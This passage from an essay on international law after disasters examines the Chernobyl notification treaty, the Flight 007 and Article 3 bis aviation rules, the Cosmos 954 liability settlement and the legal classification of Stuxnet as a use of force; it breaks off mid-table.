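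Glaus and colleagues studied Swiss floods and flood policy from the mid-nineteenth century to 2020. They found that a flood led to fundamental change only if it was large and an influential group already favoured the change. Attention from the press and parliament after the flood mattered less, which is a problem for theories that rely mainly on attention. Similarly, the historian Jan-Henrik Meyer says in *The Political Impact of Environmental Disasters* (Max Planck Institute for Legal History and Legal Theory, 2025) that disasters act as catalysts only in a society that is prepared for them.

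All of this research concerns national policy, and a treaty should be harder to obtain because many governments have to agree. The *Torrey Canyon* still fits the Swiss pattern. In 1954 Britain hosted a conference that produced a treaty against ships deliberately discharging oil at sea, and IMCO later took over administering it. When the tanker hit the reef, Britain and IMCO already had officials who worked on oil pollution.

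## Chernobyl and the duty to report an accident

Five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other countries. The oil treaties that followed the *Torrey Canyon* had taken almost three years. Governments moved faster after Chernobyl partly because experts had drafted the treaty's central phrase two years before the explosion. That phrase contains no figure for how much radiation makes an accident reportable, and the state that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it must report it.

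### Sixty-eight hours

Reactor 4 exploded at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday, April 26, 1986, according to Chemistry World. A Soviet safety official later said that Moscow heard of the trouble in less than three hours, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviets Admit Experiments at Chernobyl*. When the authorities began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant, on Sunday afternoon, about 37 hours after the explosion, they had still not told any foreign government about the accident.

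Sweden detected raised radiation that Sunday, according to Ukrinform's *Chornobyl*. At 9 a.m. Chernobyl time on Monday, Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant raised an alarm after a routine check of workers' shoes, according to the campaign group WISE. The Swedes ruled out their own plant as the source and asked Moscow about the radiation. The Citizen (2018) reports that Soviet officials denied responsibility until they learned that Sweden was preparing a report for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body in Vienna that promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

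At about 9 p.m. on Monday, some 68 hours after the explosion, a Moscow newsreader read a four-sentence statement, which Time printed in full. The statement admitted that an accident had damaged a reactor, and said that victims were receiving help and a commission was at work. It did not include the time of the accident, radiation readings or advice for anyone abroad.

No treaty required the Soviet Union to tell Sweden about the accident. It arguably had the same duty to warn as Albania did in the Corfu Channel, and at the treaty talks that summer Australia's delegate said customary environmental law already contained a duty to notify. But nobody had settled how soon a state had to give a warning or what it had to include.

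### Drafts from before the accident

On May 21 the IAEA's board asked for two treaties, one on notification and one on assistance after an accident. Experts from 62 states negotiated both in Vienna between July 21 and August 15. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records their final meeting. A special session of the IAEA's General Conference adopted the treaties in September. The notification treaty needed only three states to consent, and three did so on September 26, the first day they could, so it entered into force on October 27, as the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) explains.

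The negotiators had drafts from the IAEA's staff, and the board had asked for treaties that took earlier IAEA guidelines into account, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). Experts from 19 countries, including the Soviet Union, had met in May 1984 and produced the relevant guidelines, *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). The guidelines recommended that states report an event if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The treaty repeats those words, and it also takes the word "forthwith" and most of its list of facts that a state must report from the guidelines.

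The treaty gave the rule more force and a wider reach than the guidelines had. The guidelines advised neighbouring states that might want an arrangement with each other, and several pairs of European neighbours already had one. The treaty binds every state that joins it and protects countries at any distance. Sweden's delegate said that states would be accepting a kind of binding obligation that no multilateral treaty had contained before. The American delegate recalled that his government had made a proposal in 1981, but that other governments had not been ready until the previous few months. Chernobyl was the focusing event that made them ready, and they could use wording that already existed.

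The negotiators left out the most practical part of the guidelines, a test for when a state should notify its neighbour. Notification was due once a plant had alerted off-site authorities, provided that the plant's emergency planning zone, the area where officials prepare measures like evacuation in advance, crossed the border. The test is easy to apply, but it would not have covered Chernobyl, because planning zones extend for tens of kilometres at most and the nearest foreign country was hundreds of kilometres away. The experts of 1984 had warned against basing a threshold on a single reference accident, yet their test only worked for plants near a border.

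### What the treaty requires

The Centre for International Law's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) reproduces the whole treaty in seven pages. Under Article 1, a state's duty begins when

- an accident involves a listed facility or activity that belongs to the state, or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control,
- radioactive material escapes or is likely to escape, and
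- the escape has crossed or may cross an international border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers any nuclear reactor "wherever located", which includes military reactors and those in submarines and satellites. It also covers fuel plants, waste facilities, the transport and storage of fuel and waste, and radioactive materials for uses such as medicine, industry and power in spacecraft. Its list of covered facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons.

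Article 2 requires the state to notify "forthwith" the IAEA and any country that the accident may affect, but the treaty sets no deadline in hours. The first message must give the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then promptly send what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results and the protective measures taken or planned. It only has to send data "as then available", so an unfinished investigation does not justify delaying the report.

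A dispute over nuclear weapons nearly prevented agreement. Until the day before the final meeting, the American delegate had instructions to oppose any mention of them, even an implicit one. He argued that weapons accidents and tests posed too small a hazard to the public to need such detailed rules, and he cited national security. India's delegate replied that if the weapons were as safe as their owners claimed, the owners would have virtually nothing to report. The compromise was Article 3, which doesn't mention weapons but says that states "may notify" others of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States said they would use it to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Japan's delegate hoped that states would treat Article 3 as a legal obligation, although the word "may" makes reporting optional.

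### A threshold without a number

The treaty does not specify what dose to a person or quantity of radioactive material would have "radiological safety significance". The Dutch delegate pointed out that the state where the accident happened would initially have to decide what was significant and how likely another country was to suffer. Switzerland's delegate said that European governments had just interpreted the same international radiation limits very differently after Chernobyl, and he expected them to do the same with this phrase. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define it. Canada and Portugal also complained that it lacked a proper definition.

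Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed an additional trigger. A state would have to report any accident that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own people. This is much easier for outsiders to check, because a government can hardly evacuate a town and call the accident insignificant. Some delegates objected that the board had asked only for a treaty on cross-border effects, and the proposal failed. The Dutch delegate accepted the final text on the understanding that it implicitly covered accidents of this kind. Italy's delegate would not join the consensus on Article 1. (Anyone who drafts a duty to report AI incidents has to make a similar choice between a trigger that calls for a forecast of harm and one that depends on something the reporter has visibly done.)

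The United States defended leaving the report to the state where the accident occurred, because that state would know most about it and having a single responsible party would avoid confusion in a crisis. That is true, but that state also has the strongest reason to keep quiet. Other states that think it should have notified them can take the dispute to arbitration or the ICJ, but only after trying to settle it for a year, and a state can opt out of both procedures when it joins the convention.

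### Three tests of the threshold

Chernobyl would clearly have met Article 1, though it is less clear when. Moscow knew of the explosion within three hours, but a government looking for a reason to wait could have said on Saturday that it expected the fallout to land on Soviet territory. The trigger that Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted would have removed this excuse by Sunday afternoon, when the evacuation of Pripyat began. Other countries would have had a warning about 31 hours before the television statement.

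An accident can also be grave without crossing a border. In September 1999 workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, put too much enriched uranium in a tank and set off a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them died. The authorities evacuated about 160 people and told some 310,000 to stay indoors, but hardly any radioactive material left the site. Article 1 did not require Japan to tell anyone, but the rejected trigger would have. The case for the narrower rule is that no other country had to protect itself. Switzerland objected in 1986 that a government can't be sure of this at first, because the wind may change, and that early notice also lets neighbours correct alarming rumours.

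The treaty works worst when nobody admits to an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel. The French radiation safety institute, IRSN, placed the source between the Volga and the Urals, a region that includes Russia's Mayak reprocessing plant. Russia's state nuclear company denied that there had been an accident, and no government has accepted responsibility. The duty to report falls on the state whose facility released the material, so other governments could not show which state had broken it. Nor could they easily show that the release was reportable, because the amounts that reached them were too small to harm health. IRSN thought, however, that a similar release in France would have called for protective measures within a few kilometres of the source.

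Argentina's delegate foresaw part of this difficulty in 1986, when he complained that the negotiators had dropped a "vital" article that would have required affected states to send the IAEA their own measurements of contamination. In 2017 the IAEA had to ask European governments for such measurements.

### Fukushima and Zaporizhzhia

The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck Japan at 05:46 UTC on March 11, 2011. The IAEA acted without waiting for a notification. According to the log of its emergency centre, which the IAEA later presented, it offered Japan help at 07:48, sent a first message to governments at 08:06 and faxed the responsible ministry for details at 10:39. At 11:45, six hours after the earthquake, the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update* (2011) announced that Japan had reported a heightened state of alert at the plant and no release of radiation.

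Japan reported the Fukushima accident in 2011 much faster than the Soviet Union had reported Chernobyl. However, the IAEA (2011) recorded that Japan had provided its information under Article 3 of the Early Notification Convention, the voluntary clause. This may be because most of the radioactive material ended up in the Pacific, and Article 1 protects only "another State". In 1986 Japan and six other countries had proposed covering releases into areas beyond any state's control, such as the high seas. In April 2011 the plant's operator discharged thousands of tonnes of slightly contaminated water into the ocean, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning.

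Article 1 refers to facilities under a state's "jurisdiction or control", and in war one state may have jurisdiction while another has control. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022, so Russia has physical control of it while Ukraine has lawful jurisdiction. Both have joined the treaty, so both would arguably have to report a release, and each would probably blame the other for it. The plant has repeatedly lost the outside power it needs to cool its reactors. The tenth loss began in September 2025 and lasted about a month, without a significant release. It is doubtful whether such a near miss counts as an accident from which a release is "likely to occur". Much of what other governments know about the plant comes from Ukraine's nuclear regulator and from IAEA staff who have worked there since September 2022, and much less from any duty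 to notify.

In 1986, governments did think about attacks on nuclear plants. Australia's delegate read "accident" broadly enough to include terrorism and sabotage. At the special session, Mexico proposed on behalf of a large group of developing countries that experts draft an agreement against armed attacks on nuclear installations (IAEA, *Draft Resolution on the Prohibition of Armed Attacks on All Nuclear Installations*, 1986). No such agreement exists, although a 1977 protocol on the laws of war restricts attacks on nuclear power stations.

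### Did speed make the duty vague?

India's delegate said in August 1986 that the drafts had "congenital defects" and that the meeting was missing a unique opportunity. On this view, governments accepted a weak threshold to get an agreement while the public was still frightened. The record partly supports him, since one delegate after another listed objections and then joined the consensus to finish.

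Disagreement explains the treaty's lack of a numerical threshold better than haste does. The vague phrase dates from 1984, when nobody was in a hurry, and governments have had forty years to improve it. After Fukushima, Russia proposed amending the treaty, and the IAEA's action plan of September 2011 asked the parties to consider such proposals, but they have not adopted an amendment. Under Article 14, an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all parties, now more than eighty states, and binds only those that accept it. A smaller and more similar group of countries quickly agreed on a firmer rule for when to report. In 1987 the European Community required its members to report when they take measures to protect their populations from a radiological emergency, which is close to what Austria, Italy and Switzerland had wanted.

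The evidence that the duty changed behaviour is also mixed. Japan would probably have reported the Fukushima accident without any treaty, because the earthquake and tsunami were on television around the world. The treaty's practical benefits are clearer. In 1986 Sweden had to ask Moscow through diplomatic channels and wait for an answer. Article 7 now requires every party and the IAEA to have a contact point available at all hours. A government that wants to report an accident knows whom to call and what to tell them. The ruthenium episode suggests that the duty does much less to make a reluctant government report, at least when the release is too small for other countries to prove that it mattered.

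## Flight 007 and Cosmos 954 under treaties already in force

Flight 007 and Cosmos 954 both fell under treaties that governments had joined years earlier. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Flight 007, a Korean airliner, and governments responded by adding an article to the treaty on civil aviation. In 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite, scattered radioactive debris over Canada, which claimed compensation under the treaty on damage by space objects. The Soviet Union paid half of the claim without accepting liability. Governments and courts still base arguments on the wording of the aviation article, but they can quote almost nothing from the settlement with Canada.

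### An airliner over Sakhalin

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 was a Boeing 747 flying from New York to Seoul by way of Anchorage. On September 1, 1983, it strayed hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Kamchatka and Sakhalin, where the Soviet Union had important military bases. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. After Russia handed over the flight recorders ten years later, investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, concluded that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading.

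The Soviet government at first denied knowing what had happened to the plane. It then admitted that its pilot had stopped the flight, and defended him by citing every state's sovereignty over its airspace. It said that the airliner was spying for the United States and had ignored signals and warning shots. It also said that Soviet border law allowed force against such an intruder.

Western governments replied that a state may order a stray airliner to land but may not destroy it. They proposed a UN Security Council resolution that called such force incompatible with "elementary considerations of humanity", a phrase from the Corfu Channel judgment. Nine of the fifteen members voted for it, enough to pass it without a veto, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

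The 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation required states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they made rules for their military planes, but it did not define the phrase, so it did not settle the argument. Earlier incidents had not clarified it either. Bulgaria shot down an Israeli airliner in 1955 and Israel shot down a Libyan one in 1973, and both governments said the pilots had disobeyed orders. ICAO's guidance already recommended that intercepting aircraft not use weapons against civil planes, but it was not binding.

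### The wording of Article 3 bis

ICAO's member states met in Montreal and unanimously adopted an amendment, Article 3 *bis*, on May 10, 1984. (*Bis*, Latin for "twice," marks an article inserted after an existing one.) In the English text of the *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, published by Latvijas Vēstnesis, the contracting states "recognize that every State must refrain" from using weapons against civil planes in flight. If a state intercepts a plane, it must not endanger the people on board or the safety of the aircraft.

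People usually recognise something that already exists, so the verb suggests that the ban was older than the amendment. The preamble's stated desire to "reaffirm" the principle supports this reading, as does the duty on "every State", since a treaty can normally bind only its parties. The French version, which McGill University reproduces, uses the equivalent verbs, *reconnaissent* and *réaffirmer*.

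If the ban was already law in 1983, the Soviet Union broke it by shooting down Flight 007. The article doesn't mention the flight, so Soviet delegates could vote for it without admitting anything. That probably helped make the vote unanimous.

"Must refrain" is an obligation, even though "refrain" sounds mild. The UN Charter uses the same verb in its ban on force between states. The sentence makes no exception for a plane that is spying or ignores an order, so a pilot's disobedience does not give a state permission to fire. Other paragraphs of the article address the Soviet complaints. A state may require an intruding civil aircraft to land, the aircraft must obey, and each state must prohibit the deliberate misuse of planes on its register.

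The only exception comes from a saving clause, under which the ban does not modify "in any way" the rights and obligations of states under the UN Charter. The most important of these rights is self-defence against an armed attack. A government could invoke it if hijackers were flying an airliner towards a city, but hardly if a plane had merely lost its way. States have never agreed on what an armed attack is, so they can also disagree about when the exception applies.

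The amendment needed 102 ratifications. The treaty database entry *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, from LegaCarta, lists its entry into force as October 1, 1998. Until then, for fourteen years, anyone who wanted to rely on the ban had to argue that it was customary law.

Augustin (1998), in *ICAO and the Use of Force Against Civil Aerial Intruders*, rejects the common claim that Article 3 *bis* states customary law exactly. He finds the article ambiguous and thinks custom allows force against civil intruders in exceptional circumstances. Mutalov (2026), in *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024*, thinks the article may have codified existing custom or become custom after 1984. Whether the article reflects custom matters because more than 29 ICAO members, including the United States, have not accepted the amendment.

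The two views are closer than they seem. Few governments have since claimed a right to destroy an airliner solely for trespassing, so this part of the ban is secure as customary law. Augustin's doubts are stronger in marginal cases, such as a small plane dropping leaflets or a warship mistaking an airliner for a fighter. Both cases arose before the article entered into force.

### Iran Air 655 and the Cuban shootdown

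On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's crew had mistaken the Airbus for an Iranian fighter. The US government expressed regret but called the shooting self-defence, the kind of right that the saving clause preserves, so it did not have to challenge the ban itself.

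Iran sued the United States in the ICJ, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court had ruled. The United States paid $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims *ex gratia*, meaning that it did not admit a legal duty to pay. The court therefore never decided whether shooting down an airliner by honest mistake can count as self-defence.

Mutalov thinks a mistake is no defence under Article 3 *bis*, because the article doesn't depend on intent or negligence. In his view, a mistake might at best reduce the compensation. He was writing about an Azerbaijani airliner that Russian air defences hit over Chechnya in December 2024, during an alert for Ukrainian drones. Thirty-eight of the 67 people on board died. His reading fits the article's text, but not every government that has fired by mistake has accepted it.

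In February 1996 Cuban fighters shot down two light aircraft belonging to Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group from Miami, and killed four people. Cuba argued that the group had repeatedly entered its airspace and dropped leaflets, and that planes used in this way did not deserve the protection owed to civil aviation. ICAO's investigators found that both shootdowns took place outside Cuban airspace.

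That July the Security Council condemned the use of weapons against civil aircraft as incompatible with "the rules of customary international law as codified in article 3 bis". No member voted against the resolution, though Russia and China abstained. Although the article would not enter into force for another two years, the resolution settled, at least for the Council, that it stated existing law rather than new law. Mutalov points out that this helps against states that never accepted the amendment. It also held the United States, which had supported the resolution, to a rule it had not ratified.

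### MH17 and the question of war

On July 17, 2014, a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 on its way from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur, killing all 298 people on board. The plane was over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. In March 2022, Australia and the Netherlands brought a claim against Russia before the ICAO Council, a body of 36 member states that can decide disputes under the Chicago Convention. Russia left the proceedings in June 2024 because it denied the Council's jurisdiction, according to Meduza's *U.N. aviation authority rules Russia responsible for 2014 downing of Malaysia Airlines* (2025).

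On May 12, 2025, the Council ruled that the claim was well founded in fact and law, and issued its reasons on June 30. The Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Eleven Years Since the Downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17* (2025) reports that the Council ordered the three governments to immediately begin negotiating full reparation. The statement adds that on July 9 the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, under a different treaty.

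Pezzano (2026) notes in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention* that this was the Council's first decision on the merits of any dispute. The decision's most important passage concerns Article 89 of the convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in wartime. The Council reasoned that a state does not violate Article 3 *bis* if it uses force in accordance with the UN Charter, or conducts operations in an armed conflict in accordance with the laws of war. On this reasoning, a commander who fires at an airliner without taking the precautions that the laws of war require would still violate Article 3 *bis*.

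Russia appealed to the ICJ on September 18, 2025. It calls Article 89 a "military exclusion clause" that excludes armed conflict from the convention. It also disputes the standard of proof and denies that the shootdown is attributable to it, according to the Centre for International Law's *The International Courts & Tribunals Bulletin* (2025).

Russia's reading has some support in the text, because Article 89 doesn't require a state to fight lawfully. Pezzano answers that a state that starts a war by aggression cannot use the war to escape its treaty duties. But he concedes that this is hard to apply to MH17, since no authoritative body has found that Russia was committing aggression in eastern Ukraine in 2014. The Council's reasoning is a better answer because it doesn't depend on who started the war.

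Russia may also have appealed too late. A state has 60 days to appeal from the day it receives notice of a decision, and Russia filed 80 days after the date of the written decision. Whether it missed the deadline depends on when it received the notice. Mutalov finds the timing surprising and says it is unclear whether missing the deadline would prevent the court from hearing the case.

The court gave Russia until June 29, 2026 to file its written case, and Australia and the Netherlands until January 29, 2027 to reply. Russia says it filed on the last day, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. In the same briefing, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman objected that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. She is right, and the convention allows an appeal to independent judges for that reason. The ICJ has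 also held that settling disputes does not make the Council a court.

In November 2026 the spokeswoman said that Russia had nine grounds of appeal and that the Council's decision was "frozen", according to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, an appeal does suspend this kind of decision, so for now Russia has no enforceable duty to negotiate.

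If the judges accept Russia's reading of Article 89, the ban will still cover a peacetime case like Flight 007 but not an airliner hit during a war, which is now the greater danger. Their decision also matters to Iran, which shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020 while expecting an American attack, and to the four states that have brought that case to the Council. In April 2025 Iran filed its own appeal at the ICJ, *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*. No government has responded to these disputes by asking to repeal Article 3 *bis*. In 2025 ICAO's members unanimously adopted a resolution on the risks of conflict zones, and ICAO cited both the resolution and the article in a 2026 warning about military threats to airliners.

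### A reactor falls on Canada

Cosmos 954 was a Soviet satellite carrying a uranium-fuelled nuclear reactor. It re-entered the atmosphere on January 24, 1978, four months after its launch, and broke up over northwestern Canada. *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces Canada's claim and the agreement that settled it.

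The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Later that day the Soviet ambassador said that any surviving parts might have come down near the Aleutian Islands, and that the reactor's design ensured that it would be completely destroyed on re-entry. Searchers then found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered pieces were radioactive, and some had lethal levels of radioactivity.

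The Soviet Union offered to send specialists, but Canadian officials said they urgently needed answers about the reactor. The Soviet Union took almost two months to give its first substantial reply. Meanwhile, Canada searched for the debris with American help. It later claimed less than half of the operation's cost.

| Period in 1978 | Total cost (C$) | Amount claimed (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 to April 20 | 12,048,239 | 4,414,349 |
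| April 21 to October 15 | 1,921,905 | 1,626,826 |
| Both | 13,970,144 | 6,041,175 |

Canada's claim covered equipment, services, transport and temporary infrastructure. The Press' *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979) reported that the claim was believed to include extra travel, overtime and rentals but not regular salaries. Canada said it had asked only for costs it would not have had without the satellite. Canada dated the claim January 23, 1979, one day before the first anniversary of the crash, because the treaty normally gives a state one year to make a claim.

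### Is a search "damage"?

The treaty, the 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects (Liability Convention), makes the launching state "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, so the victim does not have to prove fault. It defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Cosmos 954 had not injured anybody or hit a building, and nearly all of the bill was for searching for the debris and removing it.

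Canada argued that radioactive debris had damaged its property by making part of its land unfit for use. It also argued that international law obliges a victim to limit its losses, so the cost of doing so was part of the damage. Finally, it argued that the convention requires compensation that restores the victim to the condition it would have been in without the damage, which for contaminated land means a clean-up.

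This argument is convincing for the places where searchers found dangerous fragments. It is weaker for the empty land they had to cross first, because the promise of restoration applies only once there is damage to repair. The 1969 treaty on oil pollution expressly counts the cost of preventive measures as damage, and the Liability Convention does not. But if search costs don't count, a government would have a better claim if it left the debris in place until somebody picked it up, and it is hard to believe the drafters wanted that.

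Canada also argued under general international law that the satellite had violated its sovereignty by the "mere fact of the trespass". Governments had accepted satellites overhead since Sputnik, but this one had come down through Canadian airspace. The Trail Smelter tribunal had rejected a similar American argument against Canada. *After the Fall*, an analysis of Canada's claims, contends that the Liability Convention ruled out this second ground even if it was plausible. The objection is strong because a right to be paid for trespass alone would make the convention's definition of damage pointless.

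The two governments settled the matter without a ruling, in a protocol of three short articles signed on April 2, 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite, and Canada agreed to accept it. The official text from the Government of Canada (1981) contains no express admission of liability, and neither article on the payment mentions damage or the Liability Convention. The Soviet government may have accepted that half of the costs were damage, or it may have accepted none of them as damage and paid to end an embarrassing dispute.

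Either government could have asked for a claims commission under the Liability Convention. The award would have bound them only if both had agreed, but the commission would have had to give reasons, which later governments could have used.

### The 1992 principles and later debris

The UN General Assembly addressed search costs in 1992, when it adopted principles on nuclear power sources in space. Under Principle 9, compensation includes "duly substantiated expenses for search, recovery and clean-up operations", among them the cost of help from other countries. This closely matches what Canada had claimed. In contrast to the Soviet silence of January 1978, a state whose nuclear-powered satellite is malfunctioning and may fall to Earth should warn the countries concerned in good time and promptly answer their requests for information. Reactors used in low orbits should afterwards be moved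 to a higher orbit, so that their radioactivity can decay before they come down.

These principles are soft law, and they cover only nuclear power sources that generate electricity on board spacecraft. They therefore strengthen a claim like Canada's without changing the Liability Convention's definition of damage. A country that spends millions searching for a toxic fuel tank from an ordinary rocket still has to argue as Canada did.

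LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* notes that states had applied the convention's liability rules only once up to 2005, for Cosmos 954, and there appears to have been no formal claim since. When an American and a Russian satellite collided in 2009, neither government claimed compensation from the other. In 2024 a piece of discarded equipment from the International Space Station went through the roof of a house in Florida, but the convention does not cover damage that a launching state's object does to its own nationals, so the family turned to American law.

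Canada's case might still persuade a government to pay for a clean-up, since the Soviet Union did pay something. But a lawyer can cite the settlement only as proof of the amount paid. The same is true of the $61.8 million for Iran Air 655, a much larger payment for a much worse disaster. Article 3 *bis*, by contrast, gave people who had nothing to do with Flight 007 a written rule to apply. The Security Council used it against Cuba, and the ICAO Council used it against Russia, whose predecessor had voted for it. The drafters left open what its saving clause means and how it applies in war, and the ICJ must now decide how much that leaves unsettled.

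## Stuxnet, NotPetya and the use of force in cyberspace

Nobody disputed that the missile that hit Flight 007 was a use of force, only whether the Soviet Union had an excuse for firing it. A computer operation is harder to classify because the people who wrote the UN Charter's ban on force in 1945 had armies and bombs in mind. Stuxnet, malicious software that wrecked machines at an Iranian nuclear plant, gave lawyers their clearest example of force by computer. They had worked out the rule it illustrates years earlier, and no government, including Iran's, appears to have publicly applied that rule to Stuxnet, although many accounts credit the incident with settling when a computer operation counts as force.

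### What happened at Natanz

At the Natanz plant in Iran, thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas to enrich it for use in reactors or, at higher levels, in bombs. Security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the software used to attack the plant, in 2010. ICRC's *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a press account reprinted in the Red Cross casebook on the laws of war, attributes the software to the United States and Israel. According to this account, the last of a series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then running.

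Stuxnet is not known to have killed anyone, and estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary. Salon's *Stuxnet attack was "act of force," say NATO researchers* (2013) put the delay at three years, while American officials had put it at 18 months to two years. Some experts doubted it was even that long, because Iran replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

In November 2010 Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. He did not call this a use of force or an armed attack. Iran never explained why, but it had reasons to play down the damage. The UN Security Council had also imposed new sanctions that June because Iran would not stop enriching uranium, which made it a poor forum for a complaint about damaged centrifuges. The United States and Israel never officially admitted responsibility,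 and other governments did not comment publicly on how the law applied.

### Force and armed attack

The UN Charter does not define "use of force" or "armed attack", but in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment the ICJ treated an armed attack as the gravest form of force. It held that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training rebels, but that giving them money was only unlawful intervention. It also said that sending armed bands into another country is an armed attack if the operation's "scale and effects" would have made it more than a frontier incident had regular troops carried it out.

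A state that suffers force below the level of an armed attack can demand reparation and take countermeasures, but in the court's view it may not respond with force. The United States disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. If Stuxnet was unlawful force, Iran could have responded with force under the American view, so Washington had a good reason not to call it that.

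The court used "scale and effects" to identify armed attacks. The Tallinn Manuals apply the phrase to uses of force as well.

### Where the Tallinn experts agreed and split

In 2007, before Stuxnet, floods of internet traffic blocked the websites of Estonian banks, newspapers and ministries during a quarrel with Russia over a Soviet war memorial. Jensen's 2018 paper *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* singles out that incident as part of the reason CCDCOE, the cyber defence centre in Estonia, began the Tallinn project. The first manual, *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (Schmitt, 2013), lists Stuxnet alongside the attacks on Estonia and the 2008 attacks on Georgia as events that had focused governments' attention. The second, *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017), replaced it and added much more on peacetime law.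 It names lawyers who advise governments as its main intended readers.

Rule 69 of the second manual counts a cyber operation as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would be force. This moves the question to what counts as force elsewhere, and the experts acknowledged that the law has no well-defined threshold. In a passage that SecurityWeek quotes, they agreed on a minimum, which was that any cyber operation that harms people or damages objects is force. For less destructive operations, they listed eight factors that governments would probably consider:

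- severity, meaning how much harm the operation does and to what,
- immediacy, or how soon the harm follows,
- directness, or how short the chain of causes is,
- invasiveness, or how far the operation intrudes into secure systems,
- measurability, or how easily the victim can count the damage,
- military character,
- the extent of a state's involvement, and
- presumptive legality, since the law generally permits acts such as propaganda and spying unless a specific rule forbids them.

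The experts gave severity the most weight. They offered the list as a prediction of how governments would judge an operation, so meeting five of the eight factors does not by itself make an operation a use of force.

Stuxnet could be classed as a use of force without weighing the factors, because breaking centrifuges meets the minimum. Michael Schmitt, the American law professor who directed both manuals, told The Washington Times (2013) that the experts unanimously considered it an act of force. They were divided on whether its effects were severe enough to make it an armed attack. Some thought they were, unless those responsible could claim anticipatory self-defence. The second manual, published four years later, records the same division.

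News outlets made the finding sound stronger. Salon reported that the attack was illegal according to the manual, but a use of force is lawful in self-defence, and the experts had left open whether the attack qualified. Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, attributed the finding to NATO in the headline of *US, Israel cyber attacks on Iran act of force* (2013). It suited the broadcaster to repeat a legal charge that Iran's government had not made. But the manual contains only the views of the experts who wrote it, as CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* makes clear, and neither NATO nor any of its members had adopted the finding.

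### Was physical damage already the test?

Schmitt had proposed most of the eight factors in a 1999 article, and American military lawyers were already discussing computer attacks in similar terms that year. In September 2012, when Stuxnet was famous, the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, said in a speech that cyber operations that cause death, injury or significant destruction would probably count as force. His three examples were hypothetical: causing a nuclear plant to melt down, opening a dam above a populated area, and disabling air traffic control so that planes crash. None of them resembles Natanz, where the damage was to machines inside one guarded plant.

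Stuxnet showed that software could meet the existing test of physical damage, and it gave the experts a real case for finding out how far they agreed. The case is least helpful for the operations that governments face most often, which block services, steal files or erase data without breaking any equipment.

### What governments count as force

After the manuals, governments began to publish their own views of how international law applies in cyberspace. The Dutch foreign minister sent one to parliament on July 5, 2019 (reproduced in CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*), and France published another that September. Most later positions also compare an operation's scale and effects with those of conventional force. Australia's 2020 position, for example, refers to "traditional kinetic operations", meaning those that use physical weapons.

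*International Legal Perspectives on Cyber Operations*, a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu of CCDCOE, covers the positions of NATO's members at the start of 2026. According to *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, a summary in the trade publication ComplexDiscovery, the allies all judge an operation by its effects rather than its means. Their recurring examples, damaged critical infrastructure and downed aircraft, are closer to Koh's hypotheticals than to Stuxnet. Many allies would also consider severe non-physical harm, including economic harm.

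Governments differ on how far economic harm alone can count.

| State | Year | Grave economic harm without physical damage |
|---|---|---|
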